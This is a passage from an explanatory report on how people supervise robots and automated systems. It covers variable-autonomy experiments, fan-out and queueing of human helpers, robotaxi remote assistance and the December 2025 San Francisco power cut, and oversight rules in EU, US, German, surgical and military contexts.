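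Few of these experiments involved robots. In most of them, a person saw the AI's advice and then made every decision, whereas someone supervising a robot steps in only occasionally. The supervisor may also notice things the robot's sensors can't detect, such as a diner who looks unwell. The results are a reason to doubt that a human check always helps, but they can't show how often supervisors of robots do harm.

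They also leave out catastrophic errors. Suppose a supervisor interrupts 20 good bites for every time the supervisor stops the fork from hitting the diner's teeth. About 95 per cent of the interventions would be unnecessary, yet the diner might still be glad to have them.

### Less automation, or more practice

If passive watching is the problem, a designer could leave people part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested this idea with 30 people and a simulated control task. The level of automation determined whether the person, the computer or both handled each step: generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The automation occasionally failed, and people then had to work manually.

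People performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered best from failures when they had been doing some of the actions themselves. Having the computer choose between options reduced workload and improved awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the later meta-analysis, in which the sharpest losses occurred where a computer starts choosing actions. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving it to either one alone. The benefit of intermediate automation therefore depends on which part of the task the person keeps.

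For a feeding arm, this suggests that a carer who regularly guides the fork will be better at stepping in when a bite goes wrong than one who only approves each bite on a screen. But guiding the fork takes much of the time the arm was supposed to save.

Operators could keep their skills through practice without giving up so much automation. Bainbridge suggests that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Neither can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than set responses. She advises against making the machine fail deliberately to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

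Practice does little to keep people vigilant. Someone who steers the arm skilfully every morning can still be looking at their phone instead of the arm at lunch. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. That would suit a feeding arm, which can usually retract its fork and wait, better than a car in fast traffic or an aircraft in flight.

### Letting the operator switch

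A person can also keep some practice and awareness by switching between manual and automatic control as conditions change. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested this with a simulated wheeled robot in a maze. Operators drove it to the far end and back using a camera view and a map. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made its autonomous navigation worse. In another, they distracted the operator by asking whether the two three-dimensional shapes on each of ten cards were the same.

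Each operator used three kinds of control: a joystick only, automatic driving to points they clicked on the map, and a mode that let them switch between the two with a button. The table gives averages for 23 people.

| Control | Time | Collisions | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Automatic driving only | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Operator switches between them | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

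Switching was faster than either method alone and as safe as automatic driving, so it beat the better of the two by the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues used. One reason is that the person and the robot had trouble in different places, and each could take over where the other struggled.

Deciding when to switch took effort. Some participants called this version "more stressful and demanding" than automatic driving but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it. Looking after a robot also slowed people down on the cards, despite their being told to prioritize them. They took about 33 seconds without the robot and 39 to 42 seconds with it, whichever control they used.

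The experiment provides little evidence about rare failures, because operators had practised with both the noise and the cards and encountered each twice on every run. A supervisor who sees one fault a fortnight might not recognise it in time to press the button.

### Letting the robot switch as well

If a distracted operator forgets to switch, the robot's software could do it for them. In mixed-initiative control, either side can change the level of autonomy. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, added this ability to the robot in the maze. A planning program calculates how fast the robot could be moving towards its goal if nothing were in the way. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get a shortfall, then updates a running average:

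new average = 0.06 × current shortfall + 0.94 × previous average

The first version changed who was in control when the average passed 0.07 metres per second. Suppose the operator turns to the cards and the robot stops, so the shortfall rises from 0 to 0.1 and stays there. The average is 0.006 after one update and passes 0.07 after 20, so a brief pause does not trigger a switch. In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The researchers replaced the single threshold with overlapping ranges and added a rule that the software should not switch while the robot is reversing, since the operator is probably trying to get it out of a tight spot.

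Sixteen people from the first experiment came back about seven months later. They finished in an average of 374 seconds when both they and the software could switch, and 392 seconds when only the software could. They had taken 419 seconds when only they could switch. Workload was also lower with the software's help, and lowest when the software did all the switching.

Practice may explain much of these gains, because everyone had already driven through the same maze in the earlier experiment. When both the person and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and for four people it made none. It may still have helped by letting people concentrate on the cards. One participant said that even if they completely neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

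The advantage disappeared on a real robot. Twelve people drove it through part of a university building, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. They averaged 328 seconds when only they could switch, 350 when the software could switch too, and 366 with the joystick alone. Only the difference between 328 and 366 seconds was statistically significant.

Chiou and colleagues blame a struggle for control. For example, an operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software had no information about the operator's reason, so it would calculate that the robot was no longer making progress towards its goal and switch to automatic driving. The operator would then switch back. Runs averaged 15 switches when both the operator and the software could make them, and nine when only the operator could. The more often the software switched, the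 longer the run took, although this may be partly because struggling operators triggered more switches. Several participants found the software intrusive.

### When shared initiative works

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) reports better results from a simulated wilderness search. One person supervised 200 robots looking for five missing people. Each missing person had left ten belongings nearby, and hundreds of unrelated objects were scattered across the map. When a robot found something, the supervisor had to decide whether it was relevant.

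The searchers worked under three arrangements. In the first, they chose where to go, and some of them automatically searched more closely around any object the supervisor had marked as relevant. In the second, the supervisor decided when the searchers could choose for themselves and when they had to follow orders. In the third, a mixed version, the searchers chose their own areas, but the supervisor could redirect them at any time.

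A first experiment with 12 people found no significant difference between the arrangements in the main results. The researchers then made the searchers slower and their sensors worse, so that good human decisions would matter more. In this second experiment, with 18 people, the mixed version had the highest estimated probability of finding a missing person, at about 57 per cent. The searchers did worst when they decided everything themselves, covering almost 90 per cent of the ground but spending too little time in the promising areas.

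The mixed version found about as many missing people as the version in which the supervisor had full control. Its clearest advantage was a lighter workload for the supervisor. When the supervisor had full control, searchers spent 18 per cent of the time idle, waiting for instructions, and each object waited an average of 923 time steps to be classified. In the mixed version, no searcher was idle and the average wait was 550 steps.

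Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative needs people and robots with different strengths, robots that can make progress without waiting for a person, and an interface that lets the person quickly see and change what the robots are doing. The university robot could make progress without waiting, but its interface partly failed because operators couldn't easily tell the software that their goal had changed.

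A wrong decision also had very different consequences in the two experiments. If a supervisor sends ten of 200 searchers to the wrong place, the other 190 carry on, but if the software takes a single robot away from its operator in the middle of a manoeuvre, all work stops until the operator regains control. The wilderness searchers also changed to a closer search only after the supervisor had marked an object as relevant, whereas the university robot's software had to infer what its operator wanted from the robot's speed.

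Chiou and colleagues suggest that the operator and the software could negotiate before control switches between them, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse. This would have helped the person trying to read the hazard sign, but it would help an operator who has stopped paying attention only if the software goes ahead with the switch when it gets no reply.

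## How many robots can one person support?

In the simulated wilderness search, one person could supervise 200 robots because the robots kept working while they waited for a decision. If robots stop whenever they need help, one person can support fewer of them, and the number depends mainly on how long each robot works acceptably without attention (its neglect time) and how long each contact with a person takes (its interaction time).

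### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, assume that a robot usually performs worse the longer its user ignores it. They set a minimum acceptable level of performance, and the neglect time ends when the robot drops below that level. For a simple robot that drives in a straight line, this happens when it meets an obstacle or reaches the next turn. Their estimate of how many robots one person can operate, which they call fan-out, is

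fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. It takes up one minute of the person's time in every ten, so one person can support ten robots, a fan-out of 9/1 + 1 = 10. The person helps each robot in turn for a minute and finishes with the tenth just as the first needs help again.

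Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds raises the fan-out to 19. But some ways of increasing neglect time don't help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A robot that follows instructions written in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves.

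Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. People raced in groups of eight for cash prizes, and each person had 18 robots and ten targets to find. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off obstacles and carried on, and a third could see nearby obstacles and plan a path around them. The table gives the average number of robots each person kept moving at once.

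| Type of robot | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% of the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans around obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same planning robots had a fan-out of five in one maze and nine in another, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of the task. Their fan-out in the denser maze also fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when people used a smaller screen and had to scroll to see the whole maze.

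Neglect time also depends on the user. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing robots at random and timing how long they made progress. The figures were too high because users redirected robots heading for a dead end and gave them short, easy goals, not trusting them with long ones. Olsen and Wood then switched to measuring how long a robot was active between commands. Real robots can crash, unlike the ones in this study, so people would probably trust them less and check on them more often.

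The interaction time each robot needs may grow with the number of robots. A person with several robots has to choose which one to help and remember what it was doing before they can solve its problem and give it a command. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, people kept 4.4 of them moving instead of 1.6, but the calculated effort per contact rose by about 40 per cent. This evidence is indirect because they could not observe the effort and calculated it from the fan-out equation.

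### When requests arrive together

The schedule for ten robots works only if their requests are evenly spaced. If all ten stop at once, the last one waits nine minutes for help, and the average wait is 4.5 minutes.

Even ordinary variation causes queues. Suppose each robot still averages 9 minutes of work and 1 minute of help, but both times vary randomly. If they follow exponential distributions, as queueing theorists often assume, a robot waits an average of two minutes for help to begin. Only about 7.5 robots are working at any moment, compared with nine under the perfect schedule. With five robots instead of ten, the average wait falls to about half a minute, but the person is idle about half the time.

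If two people look after 20 robots together, the average wait is 1.4 minutes instead of 2 minutes, because a robot can get help from whichever person is free. Two people still can't keep up if all 20 suddenly need help at once.

The fan-out estimate leaves out this waiting. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added it to predictions of how many drones one operator could control. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with other drones, is working out a solution, or hasn't yet noticed that something has changed. In their simulation, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67 per cent, and most of the delay came from operators not noticing changes.

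The prediction fell by 36 per cent even for a highly automated system in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. That reduction would cut a fan-out of ten to about six. The reduction could be quite different for other kinds of robot, but the result suggests that vigilance is a problem here too, because automation shortens the queue more easily than it keeps the operator aware.

### Choosing which robot to help

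When several robots need help at once, somebody or something has to put them in order. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, gave this job to software and let the robots learn from the help they received. The robots share one policy, so a correction to one can improve them all. At each time step, the software does the following:

1. It gives every robot a priority score based on its situation and the current policy.
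2. It leaves each person with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if that robot is still a high priority.
3. It sends anyone who is free to the highest-ranked robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available.
4. It adds the actions of people who are steering robots to the training data and updates the shared policy.

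The best version gave priority first to robots that had failed and needed a reset, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, then to robots that seemed likely to fail soon. At the start, however, it ignored the failed robots, because a poor policy will soon fail again after a reset and people's time is better spent teaching the policy.

Hoque and colleagues scored each rule by its return on human effort:

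return on human effort = (people / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + human time)

One unit of human time is 100 time steps, and adding 1 to the total prevents division by zero. Suppose ten people help 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks and spend 499 units of time on it. The return is 0.1 × 1,000 / (499 + 1) = 0.2. If the robots complete the same tasks with 249 units of help, the return is 0.4.

This score is useful for comparing rules with the same staff, but a company could not use it to decide how many people to hire. Human time includes only the time people spend helping, not the time they spend standing by. With the same 1,000 tasks and 499 units of help, increasing the staff from ten people to 20 raises the return from 0.2 to 0.4, although the company has twice as many people to pay.

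In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the best version's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the rules it was compared with. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube with a robotic hand. The best version completed more of each task than any other rule, but on the cube task its advantage in return on human effort was smaller, and the robots needed more resets. Two of the other rules were weak by design, since one helped robots at random and another only reset those that had failed. The supervisors were software that had perfect awareness and switched between robots without delay. These assumptions remove most of the problems that Cummings and Mitchell found.

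The results were much closer in a test with real people, where two people helped four robot arms push cubes to target positions. The best version beat the others by only a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people pushed the cube in different but equally good ways, which raised the policy's uncertainty and triggered unnecessary requests for help.

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *IIFL*. Their policy scores possible actions instead of producing just one, so it can rate several highly. As in ThriftyDAgger, disagreement between policies marks a situation as unfamiliar. In a cube-pushing test with four robots and two people, the method's return on human effort was 4.5 times that of the alternatives. However, it needs more computing power, and a test with two people is weak evidence of how it would perform in a control room with dozens.

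### What robotaxi assistants do

Robotaxis are a much larger example of people helping robots remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles in the United States how their remote staff work. All except Tesla replied that these staff advise the vehicles and do not drive them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that if nobody answers a request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

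Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described how its cars get human help in its letter of 17 February. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of assistants, and the software assigns one who is available and has the right training. The assistant might suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the assistant returns to the pool. An answer typically takes a few seconds, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

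These assistants don't watch particular cars, so they avoid some of the vigilance problem, but they have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

### Why 43 cars per person is not a rate of intervention

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) cites these numbers as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input.

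The ratio can't show this because it doesn't include the number of requests. Suppose each request takes an assistant ten seconds. If the 70 assistants are busy half the time, they answer 12,600 requests an hour, or one per car about every 14 minutes. If they are busy 5 per cent of the time, they answer 1,260 an hour, or one per car about every 2 hours and 20 minutes. The ratio is 43 cars per person in both cases. It does rule out one person continuously steering each car.

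A fleet's size also includes cars that are charging or parked. Waymo's weekly totals better measure the work its cars do. With 70 people on duty around the clock, four million miles and 400,000 trips a week come to roughly 340 miles and 34 trips for each hour an assistant is on duty. These figures don't measure how often the cars request help either.

Waymo has to employ about 300 assistants to keep 70 on duty around the clock, if each works 40 hours a week. That is about ten cars per assistant, not counting the mechanics, cleaners and other local staff who also support the fleet.

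Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number of requests per mile. It told Markey that the rate has fallen materially but that the figures are trade secrets. The number would still need some explanation, because assistants also check whether a car is empty or clean, which has little to do with how well it drives.

### Advice or direct control?

Tesla's assistants can do more. Tesla says in its letter of 26 March that they can advise a car, change its path or make it edge a short distance forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, they can take direct control, but only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and the car then limits them to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

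Delays are a bigger problem when a person controls the car directly than when they only suggest a path. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.1 metres in a quarter of a second, so an operator whose video is that late sees the car more than a metre behind its real position. An assistant who suggests a path sees the same delayed video, but the car can check for a cyclist before it moves. Direct control also occupies one person for as long as the car is moving, which lengthens the interaction time and reduces the number of cars a team can support.

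The companies differ less than the words "advice" and "control" suggest. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at set angles. When Waymo wrote its letter, it had used the tool only in training. Tesla doesn't say how often its employees have taken control, so it's unclear from the letters how much the two operations differ in practice.

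### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delays that added to the congestion.

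Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars froze during rides and that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. A second Fortune article described a man who saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. His Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Waymo eventually suspended its service, had its cars pull over and returned them to depots in groups.

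Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, but an example shows how quickly a backlog can build. Suppose a team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally gets 20. A power cut raises that to 90 a minute for ten minutes. The backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 300, so a new request waits five minutes. After demand returns to normal, the team needs seven and a half minutes to catch up.

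Those ten minutes add only 700 requests to the usual 28,800 a day, an increase of 2.4 per cent. The team would need 50 per cent more people to answer every request promptly during the power cut, but a manager who looked at the daily average would conclude that the team was busy only a third of the time and had far too many people.

The ordinary queueing calculation also assumes that robots run into trouble independently. But robotaxis in the same city share software and streets, so one event can leave hundreds of them needing help with the same problem. Stopped cars may then block others and cause more requests. Several assistance centres protect a company if one fails, but they don't help much when all of them are busy.

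A company can employ enough people for the busiest hour, have its cars send fewer requests to staff, or put fewer cars on the road. Extra staff would be idle most of the time. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and it began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This will shorten the queue of requests, but some of the checks may have prevented mistakes, and Waymo hasn't published figures showing how many.

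Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and may transfer work to another centre, call in more staff or make fewer robotaxis available. Cutting the number of cars is cheap, but it works slowly if the cars are carrying passengers when the trouble starts.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so the cars might need human help more often and be less able to contact anyone who could provide it.

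### A safeguard or a hidden limit?

The companies present remote assistance as a normal safeguard. Their cars drive themselves, request advice in unusual situations and reject unsafe suggestions. If the connection fails, they pull over or stop. Waymo adds that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The cars had help from remote assistants during those miles, so the figure reflects the combined performance of the cars and the people.

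Senator Edward J. Markey suspects that the assistants conceal how much the cars still depend on people. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. It argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, even if nobody steers the cars remotely. The cars also pull over when they lose contact, which the report treats as a sign that they rely on timely human advice.

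The companies and Markey can both cite a car stopped by the roadside as evidence, because they are talking about different tasks. The car has stayed safe without human help, which supports the companies, but it may need help to finish its trip, which supports Markey. The power cut complicates this, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction may be safe for its passenger and still block a fire engine.

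The claim that cars reject unsafe advice has at least one known exception. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but it offers no evidence for either. The case does show a weakness in the safeguard, because a car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but if it asks a person what a bus is signalling because it can't tell, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

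The companies' objections to publishing a raw count of requests are reasonable, but they are arguments for agreeing on definitions and don't explain why the public should have no figures at all. Waymo says many requests never lead to advice, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says the figures aren't comparable because nobody has standardised them. A company whose cars request help before every odd manoeuvre could also look worse than one whose cars take risks without asking. Motional, another robotaxi developer, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This is encouraging, although the share can fall without any fall in the total number of interactions.

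A useful disclosure would give separate counts for requests the car resolved itself, requests where a person changed its plan, and any direct control by a person. It would also give the longest waits and the largest number of cars stopped at once. An average of requests per mile would have been almost useless for predicting what would happen when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

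## When do rules require a person, and does that help?

With better figures, regulators could see how much robotaxis depend on people. Many rules go further and require a person to be involved, sometimes regardless of how well the machine performs.

A law requiring a carer with a stop button to sit beside every feeding arm could have different purposes. If it is meant to prevent errors, such as the fork hitting the diner's teeth, researchers could test it by comparing injuries with and without a carer. If it is meant to make somebody answerable for injuries, it matters whether the carer could have prevented them and whether the diner gets an explanation and compensation. Legislators might also believe that people should make certain decisions about other people, even if a machine would decide better. Error rates can't prove that belief right or wrong, but evidence can show the drawbacks of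 acting on it and whether the carer really makes the decision.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person in an automated system may have, including correcting errors, bearing responsibility and protecting the dignity of those affected. They want lawmakers to be clear about which role the person is meant to fill. A rule can serve one of these roles and fail at another. For example, a carer who approves every bite from a feeding robot without looking prevents no errors and decides nothing, but a court can still blame them.

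Many people seem to think that some decisions belong to humans. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. These findings don't show that the belief is correct.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. A robot's AI usually counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before it goes on sale. Most robot vacuum cleaners would therefore fall outside the rule.

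The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people with this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency called automation bias;
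- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or press a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Human oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop may be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as facial images, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

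The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the evidence on vigilance is directly relevant. It gives particular reason to doubt the second item on the list. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. A supervisor who knows about the bias may still fail to notice that the robot's fork is about to hit the diner's teeth.

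These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The amendment also means that Article 14 will no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes most industrial robots. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Medical devices remain directly under the Act, so Article 14 will cover surgical robots whose AI counts as high-risk.

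Moving the rules into machinery law may leave a gap. The new machinery requirements must reflect an EU list of AI Act provisions that includes Article 14 but not Article 26. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EU workplace law separately requires training for people who use machinery, but a trained supervisor may still lack the authority to stop a production line.

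### Machines that work without an operator

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and manufacturers will have no transition period in which they can choose between the old and new rules, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The version the European Union (2026) published before the July amendment already contains rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts.

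Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The supervisor can use this function to stop the forklift, restart it (for example, after it stops behind a fallen pallet) or move it to a safe position, but not to drive it around the warehouse. They can do this only if they can see the forklift and its working area, directly or on a screen, and the forklift's protective devices are working. The forklift must not be able to run when the function is off.

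The forklift's control system must also perform the safety functions itself, without the supervisor's help, even while it carries out a remote order. The forklift must work inside a protected zone, detect people and other obstacles, or do both if the risks require it. Emergency stop buttons may back up other safeguards but can't replace them.

This division of work makes sense because the machine handles hazards that need an immediate reaction, and the person deals with unusual situations once it has stopped. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber had switched off the car's separate emergency braking and relied on the driver. But the requirements for the supervisory function don't limit how many machines one person may supervise or how long they may take to respond. A supervisor with 50 forklifts could have a complete view of each one but not enough time to watch them all.

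The regulation also covers machines that change their behaviour as they learn. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. A robot could therefore learn from its user's corrections, as long as what it learned couldn't take it outside those limits.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the United States. The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, who advise a car but don't drive it.

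Both kinds of staff need a driving licence and must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that a foreign licence counts, so they may work outside the country. It also reports that remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of smaller vehicles have no such limit, although taxi drivers in California do. The lack of a limit is odd, because driving a car remotely is probably at least as tiring as driving a taxi.

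Some of the rules set deadlines. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed why this might be useful. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and dispatchers called the company 31 times, once waiting on hold for 53 minutes. An inspector can check whether a company met a 30-second limit much more easily than whether its oversight is "effective". But the limit doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves.

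Companies must now also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether other cars got stuck at the same time. These reports will be incomplete because a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for five minutes, receives advice and drives off doesn't count. Many of the stops during the power cut might therefore never have appeared in the figures.

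The rules also let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which makes the company answerable instead of whichever assistant was advising the car. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 July 2026, although the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. The notices carry no set penalty, and the Assembly's paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. A human driver who commits the same offence would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

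Germany has separate rules for supervising driverless vehicles and for driving cars remotely. A 2021 law requires a driverless vehicle to have a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Since 1 December 2025, separate rules have also allowed people to drive cars on public roads from another location, such as a control room, according to heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars*. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes these remote-driving rules as a trial limited to five years. The time limit makes it easier to change the requirements if remote drivers have more accidents than expected.

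### Who is operating?

In surgery, a qualified person has always been present, and the question is how much of the operation they can hand over to a robot. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical Robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, which later researchers have widely adopted.

| Level | The robot | The surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every movement |
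| 1 | Guides or steadies the instruments | Steers throughout |
| 2 | Carries out a task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses and starts the task, then watches |
| 3 | Proposes plans and carries out the chosen one | Chooses or approves a plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions and carries them out | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Is not needed |

Regulators have mostly cleared robots at the bottom of this scale. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, examined 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. They used a similar scale that starts at level 1, which includes instruments the surgeon controls directly. About 86 per cent of the robots were at level 1, three reached level 3, and none went higher. These figures count robot models, not the operations performed with them.

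Robots can do more in the laboratory. *SRT-H* (2025), by Kim, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, describes a robot that performed one stage of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from dead pigs. In a sequence of 17 tasks, the robot had to find the duct and the artery, put three clips on each and cut between them. One policy used camera images to choose each instruction in ordinary language, and a second turned the instruction into movements. When something went slightly wrong, the first policy could send a correction, such as an instruction to move an arm to the left.

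The robot completed all eight test operations without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times in each one, so it succeeded by recovering well from its mistakes. It was slower than an expert surgeon, but the researchers judged its results comparable to the surgeon's.

Eight successes can't show that the robot is safe enough to work unsupervised. A robot that failed three times in ten would still complete eight operations in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The organs also didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, from the same university, stitched the intestines of living pigs in 2022. An operator chose among plans the robot had generated, and some stitches still needed a correction to the needle's position.

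Some evidence suggests that surgeons are useful as a fallback. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed more than 10,000 reports about surgical robots in the United States from 2000 to 2013. In 7.3 per cent of them, the surgical team switched to a technique that didn't use the robot, so the patient needed somebody who could finish the operation another way. Such reports are incomplete and can't show how often things go wrong. Requiring a surgeon to be present will keep protecting patients in these cases only if surgeons still operate often enough to keep their skills.

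### Human judgment and weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, which was still in force in early 2026.

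The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and for how long to activate a weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

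Critics want a stricter standard called meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013, and governments have disagreed about its meaning ever since. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as the presence of civilians. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

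The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more specific limits in 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all others, it would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack and require human supervision that allows timely intervention. In 2023, the committee's president and the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026.

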